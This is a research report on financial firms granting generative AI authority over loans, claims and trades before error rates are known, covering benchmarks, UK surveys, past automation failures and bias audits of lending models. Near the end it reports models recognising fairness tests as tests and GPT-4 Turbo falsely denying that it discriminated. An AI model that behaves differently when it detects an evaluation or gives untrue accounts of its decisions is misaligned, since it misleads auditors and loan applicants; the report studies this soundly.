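# Audacious overreach: giving generative AI high-stakes financial decisions before its reliability is established

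## What overreach means and how far finance has gone

Generative AI is software that produces text and other content from patterns in large amounts of data. Banks, investment advisers and insurers now use it to read documents, answer customers and prepare decisions. A firm overreaches when it gives such a system more authority over decisions than the evidence about the system's error rate supports. Even a strong system has too much authority if it refuses loans on its own and nobody has measured how often it refuses the wrong people. A mediocre system may do no harm if it only drafts letters that a person checks carefully.

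A hypothetical insurer decides 10,000 small claims a month for cracked phones, lost luggage and minor leaks. It buys an AI assistant that reads the claim form, photographs and policy, then drafts a decision for a claims handler to sign. During a two-week trial, handlers check 100 drafts and find nothing wrong. The head of claims, who has a backlog to clear, then lets the assistant send denials straight to customers.

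The handlers may have checked perfectly well, but 100 claims is a very small sample. An assistant that gets 2% of claims wrong still has about a 13% chance of handling 100 randomly chosen claims without a mistake (0.98^100). At 10,000 claims a month, it would make around 200 wrong decisions. During the trial, a handler also reviewed each draft before it reached the customer, but the launch removed that review from every denial. Some customers who are wrongly denied will appeal. Others will assume that the insurer knows its own policy, and the firm will never hear of those errors.

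### The phrase and the basic terms

The phrase "audacious overreach" comes from *How financial firms can maximize value, minimize risk with gen AI*, a paper by Merchant and Hodjat from the consultancy Cognizant. They list it among ten risks of generative AI and use it more narrowly than this report does, to mean unrealistic goals that end in unfulfilled promises and scepticism. They say executives overestimate what the technology can do and how soon it will pay off, fund large, speculative projects, and then cancel viable experiments along with the bad ones when early returns disappoint. They put wrong outputs under a separate risk, "misplaced trust".

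In this report, overreach means giving a system authority before there is evidence to justify it. This is wider than the sense of pursuing an unrealistic goal, though such a goal can lead a firm to trust a system too far. The two senses can also raise different concerns about the same system. Merchant and Hodjat recommend, as "a great use case", a system that advises on how much to pay for an acquisition target, and their concern is whether it earns back its cost. The wider sense raises the question of how anyone could know the system's error rate, given how few acquisitions a firm makes. Their paper is a consultancy's advice to potential clients, based on their experience and on news from around 2023. It is useful for its vocabulary and its description of executive enthusiasm, but it does not measure how often overreach occurs.

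A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously harm a customer or a firm and is hard to undo, such as refusing a loan or denying a claim. The sum can be small by the firm's standards, since £400 for a boiler repair is trivial to an insurer but a serious loss to some households. The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong by a standard the firm wrote down before testing. The standard comes first because someone who has already seen the output can usually find a reason to defend a doubtful denial.

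An escaped error is a wrong output that passes every check and reaches the customer. Suppose the assistant drafts 40 wrong denials a month and the handlers catch 30 of them, so ten escape. An autonomy tier is a defined level of independence, ranging from only making suggestions to acting without prior approval. The head of claims moved the assistant from the lowest tier to the highest for denials, which removed the handlers' check. All 40 wrong denials then reached customers, four times as many as before, although the model and its error rate had not changed.

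### Capability and reliability

Much of the confidence behind early launches comes from what the newest models can do. Capability is how hard a task a system can complete at all, while reliability is how consistently it completes tasks of a given kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that shows the gap between them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long human experts need for each of over a hundred software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. These lengths measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model can work alone.

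In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon was 16 hours or more, though METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its 80% horizon was about three hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives 3 hours and 6 minutes, a figure it credits to the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that surveys experts on AI progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as four hours. By either figure, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon to a quarter of its length or less. An earlier Anthropic model showed an even wider gap on an older set of tasks, with 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

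Neither number is an error rate for an insurer, because claims can be harder or easier than METR's tasks. If the 80% did carry over, one claim in five would go wrong, or 2,000 a month, and no firm would launch. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. A claim may depend on a blurred photograph, an exclusion clause and the customer's own account of what happened. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces people may not even agree afterwards on whether someone did the task well. But many small claims are far easier than three hours of debugging, and an assistant might get those right much more than 80% of the time.

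The insurer needs to know how much better, because a 98% success rate means 200 wrong decisions a month and a 99.9% rate means 10. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects more generally that a 50% bar does not show whether performance is dependable. METR in effect replies that the 50% and 80% trends look very similar and that it expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same course. METR may well be right about the direction, but the trends do not show how reliable a given model is today on a given firm's work.

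Failures can also be concentrated in particular kinds of task, which an average doesn't show. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If claims follow even a roughly similar pattern, an assistant with a good overall score could get nearly every claim of one kind wrong, such as those for leaks in sublet flats. A trial that happened to include no claims of that kind would not reveal the problem.

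Some evidence comes from ordinary work, though not from finance. Naam, who argues that benchmark charts overstate what AI does in practice, uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and both figures describe work inside AI companies. They still give a bank reason to be wary of assuming that a ten-minute loan file must be safe because a chart shows three hours.

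### Why firms launch early

Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from rivals. Merchant and Hodjat open with announcements from 2023 that Morgan Stanley had given its wealth advisers an assistant built with OpenAI, and that JPMorgan Chase expected AI to generate $1.5 billion in business value by the end of the year. They wrote that such news had put "incredible pressure" on other firms to invest. The publicity has continued. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, documents live deployments in insurance, payments, capital markets and fraud detection, and presents the UK as having a competitive advantage to build on. A board can learn from such publicity that a competitor has launched a system, but will seldom learn how often that system is wrong.

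Firms also expect AI to save time and money. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the AI company Taktile, said in an interview reported in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) that small business loans that once took weeks to underwrite could be approved in minutes, and that insurers could evaluate claims in hours instead of months. In a survey behind Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 73% of industry respondents named operational efficiency as the top benefit they expect from AI by 2030. These gains are easy to count and arrive in the first month, while the harm from a wrong denial shows up later, in appeals and complaints, or never appears in the firm's figures.

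Demonstrations also encourage overreach. Merchant and Hodjat call early chatbot pilots "seductive" and worry that they hide the cost of running the system at scale. Pilots can hide errors just as easily, because they show what a system can do while its fluent prose makes the occasional wrong answer hard to spot. *Its Still Not Magic* (2026), from the IFoA, the UK's professional body for actuaries, warns that an AI output can be useful, confident and wrong at the same time, and that "mostly right" is good enough for some financial tasks and dangerous for others.

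Inside a firm, the person who sponsors an AI project often gains from its launch and does not bear the consequences of its errors. For example, the head of claims can report a shorter backlog this quarter, while the wrong denials fall on customers, then on the complaints team, and perhaps on whoever holds the job two years later. This can happen without bad faith, because the sponsor sees the benefits every day and has little reason to look for the mistakes.

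Firms also have reasons not to launch. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers. It intends to use its existing senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing that involves AI, its chief data officer Jessica Rusu said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Firms' internal risk departments also remain cautious. Participants at meetings with the central bank in late 2025 said this caution may delay deployment, and they disagreed about whether so much of it was desirable, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Holding back a system can be a mistake if it would have served customers better than a slow manual queue.

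### How much authority firms have handed over

The best recent figures on this balance come from the UK. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published with the FCA on 26 October 2026, is the fourth in their series of joint surveys. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed in between, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Generative AI made up 56% of the systems firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

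A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out steps in other software as well as answer questions. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, or two firms, had given them broad autonomy. The table lists the levels of autonomy in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and what each might look like at the invented insurer. Firms could report more than one level.

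| Level of autonomy | What it might mean for small claims | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The assistant drafts and a handler decides | 80% |
| Execution within predefined rules | The assistant pays any claim under £100 that has a matching receipt | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | The assistant settles claims but needs a handler's approval for a denial | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | The assistant opens, decides and closes claims with little human involvement | 2% |

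Agents were rarer still in sensitive work. According to DIGIT, 9% of firms or fewer used them, or planned to within a year, for placing trades, making payments or signing off decisions about customers. So the plainest form of overreach, leaving an agent alone with high-stakes decisions about customers' money, was probably rare among these firms in autumn 2026.

The survey's autonomy question covers how much authority firms have granted, but overreach depends equally on what they know about errors, so the 2% is not the rate of overreach. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents may have tested them thoroughly, or may use them for something harmless. Some of the 46% may, after only a brief trial, have written rules that let an agent turn customers away. Even decision support can be overreach when handlers approve whatever the system recommends. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full respondents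 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that does neither has little way of knowing its error rate after launch.

Survey wording also makes a large difference to the figures. According to CIO Dive, a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the gap could come from how the surveys define "autonomy". If it includes any action an agent executes within set rules, the British figure rises to at least 46%.

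The survey also covers only the firms that took part, and those firms had a reason to describe their controls generously to their own regulators. Respondents may also not know how well their controls work. A manager who believes that staff review every output will report human oversight, even if staff approve outputs without reading them. The percentage of firms also doesn't show how many customers are exposed. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten largest users accounted for 62% of the systems respondents rated as highly material, so one careless large bank could matter more than dozens of careful small firms.

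The FCA's work with firms gives more direct evidence that overreach happens, but does not show how often. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reported that the poor practices the FCA published in October 2026 included overstating what AI tools can do and deploying automated customer journeys without sufficient testing. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reported that some firms had deployed tools before they had clear governance.

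## Financial firms that automated too early

Financial firms were automating decisions long before generative AI, and some of their failures left detailed public records. Regulators published findings on Knight Capital, TSB and Apple Card. Zillow described its losses in its filings. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal over a voice bot is known mainly from statements by the bank and a union.

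Most of these systems were not generative AI. Knight ran conventional trading software, TSB moved to a new banking platform, Zillow priced houses with statistical forecasts, and Apple Card had trouble passing customers' disputes from one company to another. Only the voice bot resembles the assistants banks are now installing.

The cases still help show how firms decide to launch, because a manager with an unfinished test and a fixed date faces much the same choice whatever the software does. But they are a poor guide to how much testing is enough. Conventional code usually does the same thing given the same input, so a single test order can expose a fault. A generative system may answer the same claim differently on two days, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

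### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of orders that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the sequence in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

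Knight sent orders to market through a router called SMARS, which split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To switch on the new function, Knight reused the flag (a setting carried by an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

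By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that, it would send child orders indefinitely.

Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one server. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required anyone to.

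Knight had one more chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold.

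Senior staff saw the positions building up, but their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so orders began to activate it there too.

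The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

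Knight did install the code on its servers in stages, but the orders that would use it only began to arrive on 1 August, so no stage produced results that could have led Knight to halt the next. Sending a few test orders through each server would probably have exposed the one the technician had missed. Limiting the first morning to a handful of real orders could also have exposed it, provided Knight had a kill switch, a tested way to halt the system's decisions at once. European trading rules now require algorithmic traders to have one.

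### TSB, 2018

TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, had much more formal oversight than Knight. Lloyds Banking Group had split TSB off in 2014 but continued to run the bank's IT. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, which was expected to save about £160 million a year. A Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system.

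The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, later investigated. According to its *Final Notice* (2022), TSB set a migration date of November 2017 by working backwards from a deadline at the end of that year. The bank later acknowledged that it had based the date on "very little information". In September it dropped the November date, and nine days later, before finishing a new plan, it told the public to expect the move in early 2018.

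An outside consultancy had just estimated that, at the pace of the previous five months, passing every user test would take 33 weeks, until May 2018. A shorter list of 38,848 tests would take 23 weeks, until the end of February. TSB's new plan contained 39,278 tests and scheduled nearly all of them to be finished by the end of December. The plan assumed that developers would fix faults faster and that testing would reveal no new business defects, but TSB offered no analysis to support either assumption.

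The PRA sent the bank a series of warnings as the work slipped.

| Date | What the PRA told TSB | Where the project stood |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Running test phases in parallel carried risks that decision-makers needed to see | Testing was already behind schedule |
| July 2017 | Late work could put pressure on TSB to "cut corners" | Three months remained before the first migration date |
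| 8 March 2018 | More slippage, failed tests or further cuts in scope would raise its concerns | Many defects remained |
| 4 April 2018 | Many "must-have" functions were still missing, and would TSB stop if problems persisted? | Developers were still fixing faults |
| 13 April 2018 | Adequate testing might not be possible, and TSB should set out which risks it was accepting | Five days later, eight must-have areas were still unresolved |

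This is the regulator's own account, and it shows that the PRA did not forbid the launch. In July 2017 and again in March 2018, the PRA was reassured that TSB had a later date in reserve. Even so, the bank had ample notice. TSB also departed from three of the fifteen principles it had written to guide the new plan. It ran more test phases in parallel than intended, began dress rehearsals before completing a clean trial of the data transfer, and dropped a separate phase for repeating old tests after code changes.

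The most damaging omission was the failure to test the two data centres together. TSB had designed them to run together so that one could carry on if the other failed, and it planned to test both at once under heavy load. Before the launch, its IT staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. They considered the risk that a full test might disrupt services already in use, but not the risk of skipping it. They saw the decision as purely technical, so they did not document it or refer it to senior managers. The PRA calls the omission a lost opportunity to find some of the faults. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) goes further and concludes that the test would probably have found a fault that later cut customers off from internet and mobile banking.

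TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The data transferred safely, but many customers could not log in. Phone lines were overloaded, and the branches where customers then queued had IT problems too. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some of them for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The bank did not return to normal until 10 December. The FCA found that by April 2019 TSB had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. QA Financial puts the eventual cost at about £330 million. The Bank of England announced that the FCA and PRA had fined TSB a total of £48.65 million after a discount for settling. The PRA separately fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

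The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure of TSB's system, found that it had more than 2,000 testing defects when it went live and that the board had heard of about 800, QA Financial reported. The directors had a 972-page memo to help them decide. They also had an assurance from SABIS, but the PRA judged that some of it amounted to good intentions about unfinished work.

TSB disputes that it moved everything at once, and in evidence to Parliament it called the process a "phased migration". It had moved cash machines, the mobile app and some payments beforehand. It had also planned a trial with up to 2,000 staff who were customers, or about 0.04% of its 5.2 million customers. A trial that size could show whether a payment went through, but not whether the data centres could cope with the whole customer base. The services that moved early were also simpler than the later ones,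 and some had already had failures, which TSB expected to stop as the platform matured.

Moving customers in groups would have limited the number affected. TSB had reasons not to, including cost, the difficulty of working across two providers, a belief that Lloyds would resist, and the risk that customers with several products would no longer see them in one place. Those reasons deserve some weight, but none was a reason not to test the two data centres together. That testing was especially important because the bank could not go back to the Lloyds platform once the move was complete.

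### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes with its own money and resold them through a business called Zillow Offers. The business depended on predicting what a house would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. In November the company announced it was closing the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive, according to Zillow (2021). That is equivalent to roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter.

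Zillow had at first blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), but it soon became clear that the company had misread the pandemic housing market and overpaid. It lost more than $380 million on the operation that quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow cut a quarter of its workforce.

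Zillow knew from the outset that Zillow Offers would become consistently profitable only at large scale, according to a statement in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. This gave the company a reason to buy quickly, although it learned only slowly how accurate its forecasts were. An error in a forecast made in July may not show until the house sells in October. In the meantime, Zillow was buying about three homes for every one it sold, and a shortage of resale capacity delayed some sales into the next quarter. When it announced the closure, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had not yet bought.

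Zillow seems to have lacked an exposure cap tied to results, though no single skipped test explains its failure the way the unchecked server explains Knight's. An exposure cap is a hard limit on the number, value or type of cases a system may handle. Zillow could, for instance, have held back new purchases in a city until most of its last few hundred homes there had sold close to their forecast prices. This would have reduced the loss but not eliminated it, since a sudden turn in the market would still have affected the homes Zillow already owned.

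A successful pilot might also have encouraged Zillow to expand just before its errors grew, since a forecast's accuracy in a steady market is weak evidence of its accuracy in a volatile one. Zillow had the best chance of catching this problem during the expansion, by automatically slowing purchases as recent resale prices drifted from the forecasts.

### Apple Card, 2019

In December 2017, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs agreed to offer a credit card managed through Apple's devices. Apple designed what customers saw, while Goldman lent the money and investigated disputes, such as a customer's report of a charge for goods that never arrived. Goldman's board received a warning about the disputes system on 16 August 2019, according to *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024), a summary by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The board was told the system was "not fully ready" because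 of technological problems, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Orders Apple, Goldman Sachs to Pay $90 Million* reported. The companies launched the card that month anyway.

The CFPB's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024) found that Apple had not sent some disputes on to Goldman, which was supposed to investigate them. The bureau also found that the companies had misled people buying iPhones about interest-free instalments, which had less to do with automation. Their practices affected hundreds of thousands of cardholders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple and Goldman Sachs ordered to pay $89 million* (2024). Goldman's penalty was $45 million and Apple's was $25 million, and another $19.8 million was for refunds. In September 2025 the CFPB terminated its order against Apple, which had paid its penalty.

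The contract let Apple charge Goldman $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused, PYMNTS reported. Two such periods would have cost $50 million, slightly more than the penalty Goldman paid five years later. The charge may not have decided the matter, and Apple might have waived it. But an executive comparing a bill due within months with a fine that might never come would have had a financial reason to go ahead.

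Before launch, staff could have found the broken connection between the two companies by entering a few hundred invented disputes on test phones, counting how many reached Goldman's investigators, and tracing the missing ones. After launch, comparing the number of disputes sent and received each day would also have shown that some were missing. Releasing the card to a small group first would have helped too, as long as someone checked what happened to that group's disputes, since otherwise those customers would have had to notice for themselves that nobody was replying.

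### Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2025

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced it was cutting customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls, but the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, said calls were rising and employees were being offered overtime. Within weeks the bank reversed the decision, accepting that its initial assessment had been wrong and that it still needed the roles.

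This is weaker evidence than a regulator's order. It does not establish how well the bot answered questions, because the bank could have misjudged how many staff it still needed even if the bot performed well. If the bot handles the simple calls, the remaining calls will take staff longer on average, so the workload may fall by less than the number of calls.

Commonwealth Bank could have kept its staff through a pilot and measured total staff time, repeat calls and waiting times over a few months, including a busy one. Experienced staff are also the fallback, the people or simpler system that take over when the AI stops, so letting them go weakens it. The bank could correct its mistake fairly quickly because most of what it had automated away could still be restored.

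### Automated mortgage underwriting in the 1990s

Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, was more careful with a decision at least as serious as any of these. An underwriter decides whether a mortgage is likely enough to be repaid. In the 1990s Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, a statistical system that estimated the likelihood of repayment from the application and the borrower's credit history.

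*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compares human underwriters with Loan Prospector, Freddie Mac's automated system. Freddie Mac had underwriters reassess loans it had already bought, ran the same loans through Loan Prospector, and checked both sets of judgements against the borrowers' repayment records. The system predicted default more accurately than the underwriters. Its greater accuracy also made it possible to approve more applicants, particularly those whom lenders had tended to serve poorly.

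The comparison had several strengths. It used a real outcome and measured the existing human process as well as the new one, and no applicant was denied a home because of a wrong answer during the test. However, Freddie Mac was assessing its own product with its own data, and lenders had already approved every loan in the sample. This is an example of selective feedback, where the true outcome is known for only some decisions. The comparison could not show how often either method would have rejected applicants whom lenders had refused but who would have repaid.

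US mortgage standards loosened in the following decade, and a very large number of loans failed in the crisis that began in 2007. This arguably counts against the earlier automation, because a good early record gave lenders confidence, and changing a cut-off in software takes much less effort than persuading thousands of underwriters to take more risk. But many of the worst loans came from lenders outside Freddie Mac's system, and human underwriters can follow a reckless policy too.

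The study showed that the system ranked a certain kind of borrower better than people did. Managers separately decided how much risk to accept when they chose the score needed for approval. If a lender tests a system while approving scores above 60, then lowers the cutoff to 50, it will approve borrowers of a kind that barely appeared in the old sample. The old result is weak evidence about them, especially if house prices have begun to fall or lenders have also stopped checking incomes. The later losses therefore do not overturn the original comparison, but they do show that it could not justify every later use of automated underwriting and that each substantial loosening of standards needed its own evidence.

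### What the cases share

In several of the failures, firms had useful information before the damage was done but did not change their decisions. Knight's staff had 97 emails, TSB had a forecast of its own testing pace, and Goldman's board had a direct warning. The problem was partly a lack of clear authority. Nobody at Knight was responsible for acting on the emails, and the people at TSB who dropped the data-centre test did not think they were taking a risk on the bank's behalf.

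The firms also had visible reasons to avoid delay. Knight had the exchange's opening date to meet, TSB had announced its timetable, and Goldman faced contractual charges. Zillow needed to grow before it could make steady profits. The head of claims at the invented insurer faces similar pressure from the backlog. This doesn't prove that a deadline caused any of the failures, since successful projects have deadlines too.

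The firms differed most in how easily they could undo what they had done. Commonwealth Bank could restore jobs. Zillow had to sell thousands of houses, TSB could not return to its old platform, and Knight made matters worse by removing its new code. A firm that cannot reverse a change needs stronger evidence before making it, or a smaller first step.

Hindsight makes the missing checks look more obvious than they were. Having a second technician review Knight's deployment would have cost almost nothing, but a large firm could add hundreds of such cheap checks and still miss the one that mattered. Investigators search the records of failed projects for warnings but seldom search those of successful ones, many of which probably also contain ignored emails and unfinished tests.

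These cases also cannot show how often early automation fails. They were chosen because they went wrong and left a public record, and five failures could come from 50 hasty launches or from 5,000. The selection misses unpublicized successes and unreported failures, such as when a wrongly refused customer never complains. It also leaves out disputes over whether the system was wrong, including those about algorithms that insurers use to decide claims. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would need to list launches before knowing their outcomes, then follow all of them.

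## What is known about error rates in lending and insurance claims

A firm can count its errors only if it finds out what the right decisions would have been. In lending this is slow, because a borrower may keep up payments for months or years before defaulting. Lenders usually cannot find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Insurers seldom learn which of their denials were wrong, because most customers never appeal.

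### How selective feedback hides wrong refusals

Selective feedback, which also limited Freddie Mac's comparison of its software with human underwriters, can make a poor system look good. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide 1,000 loan applications. The system approves 700, and 21 of those borrowers later default. It refuses the other 300 applicants, 120 of whom would have repaid. If the lender then raised the score needed for approval, the system would refuse another 100 of the same applicants, of whom 90 would have repaid and 10 would have defaulted.

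| | Original cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 700 | 600 |
| Borrowers who default | 21 | 11 |
| Default rate | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 120 | 210 |
| Decisions that turn out wrong | 141 | 221 |

The number of wrong decisions has risen by more than half under the stricter cut-off, but the change looks like an improvement to the lender, who can see only the first three rows.

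A lender can reasonably refuse some people who would have repaid. Of the first 300 people the system refused, 180 would have defaulted, and a lender can justify turning down such a risky group even though it can't tell which 120 would have repaid. The next 100 are a harder case, because nine in ten would have repaid. Whether they should have had loans depends on the standard the lender wrote down beforehand, such as the highest risk of default it will accept at a given interest rate. But the lender cannot easily check its estimates of risk for people it never lent to. It can look up whether they repaid other lenders, whose terms may have differed, or approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the extra losses.

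### Experiments with loan files

Many experiments give a language model two loan files that differ only in the applicant's apparent race and check whether its decisions differ. This is a narrower test than whether the decisions are correct, but it doesn't require waiting to see whether loans are repaid.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an influential early study first drafted in 2024, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now several generations old. The study took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and varied the race and credit score on each, using two races and three scores, to make 6,000 files. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files, about the same effect as a 120-point drop in credit score. It also suggested interest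 rates about 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Telling the model to use no bias eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap by about 60%.

The files in that test stated the applicant's race, which a lender would not normally give to an underwriting system. When the researchers signalled race only through names, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points, according to slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) for a talk on *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. This figure is the fairer one to compare with newer experiments, which also use names.

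*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found almost no racial gap in a model's mortgage approvals. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. They gave Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that anyone can download, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% with typically Black names. The decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name. By a rough calculation, a sample this large would very probably have revealed a true gap of 1.3 percentage points.

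In a larger audit of more recent models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The lending requests used 12 credit files from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public set of test profiles. Each request asked a model to score an applicant, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In lending, however, the ranking test was too weak to exclude a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

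Their audit also exposed a weakness in simple fairness tests. When the four files in a ranking were identical apart from the names, the models gave all four applicants the same rank. They did the same when the files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence of how the models treat race. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the researchers spread the names across files of different quality. A supplier that tests its model for a bank on obviously matched files may therefore be showing how the model behaves when it can recognise a test. Applicants also gained about a tenth of a place from being listed first, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings.

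The newer experiments suggest that a name alone has little effect on loan decisions in the models tested. They do not show that the decisions are good, because approving loans at random would also treat all names equally.

### Whether the decisions are accurate

Bowen and colleagues checked one model against what borrowers later did. They gave GPT-4 Turbo details of 1,000 loans made in 2022, this time without the borrower's race. The interest rates it suggested helped predict who would fall behind on payments, but they added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers included borrowers' actual credit scores. As in Freddie Mac's study, the sample contained only loans that lenders had approved.

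Tripathy and Buckmann cite earlier research in which language models usually did worse than established statistical models on data in columns of numbers. Language models may be more useful for extracting information from text, such as a small firm's letters and contracts. Even there, published results should be read with caution. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) left out a widely discussed University of Chicago working paper on how language models analyse companies' financial statements. The working paper had been withdrawn because a co-author reported inconsistencies when replicating its results.

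*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US fintech company's conventional lending model using data on about 80,000 personal loans. The model did not use race or gender, yet it overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The audit found these errors by comparing the model's predictions with how the loans performed. Swapping names could not have revealed them, because the model did not receive applicants' names.

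The researchers' evidence comes from loans the company made, so selective feedback applies here too. If the model overestimated women's risk, the company may also have refused some women who would have repaid, and they would not appear among the 80,000 loans. The researchers show that adding race and gender to the model would correct its estimates. That would make the predictions fairer in one sense, but many people would object to a lender using race at all.

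### Why a convincing reason may not be the real one

In many places, lenders must by law tell applicants why they were refused. A language model can write a convincing explanation in seconds, but that explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision. The model generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. If it gives the decision first, the reasons that follow are text that plausibly continues a refusal. If it writes its reasoning first, the decision may follow from that reasoning, but a detail the model never mentions could still have influenced both.

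In the mortgage experiment, Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It replied that it relied on objective criteria and took no account of personal characteristics. This was untrue, since its recommendations differed between applicants who were identical except for such characteristics.

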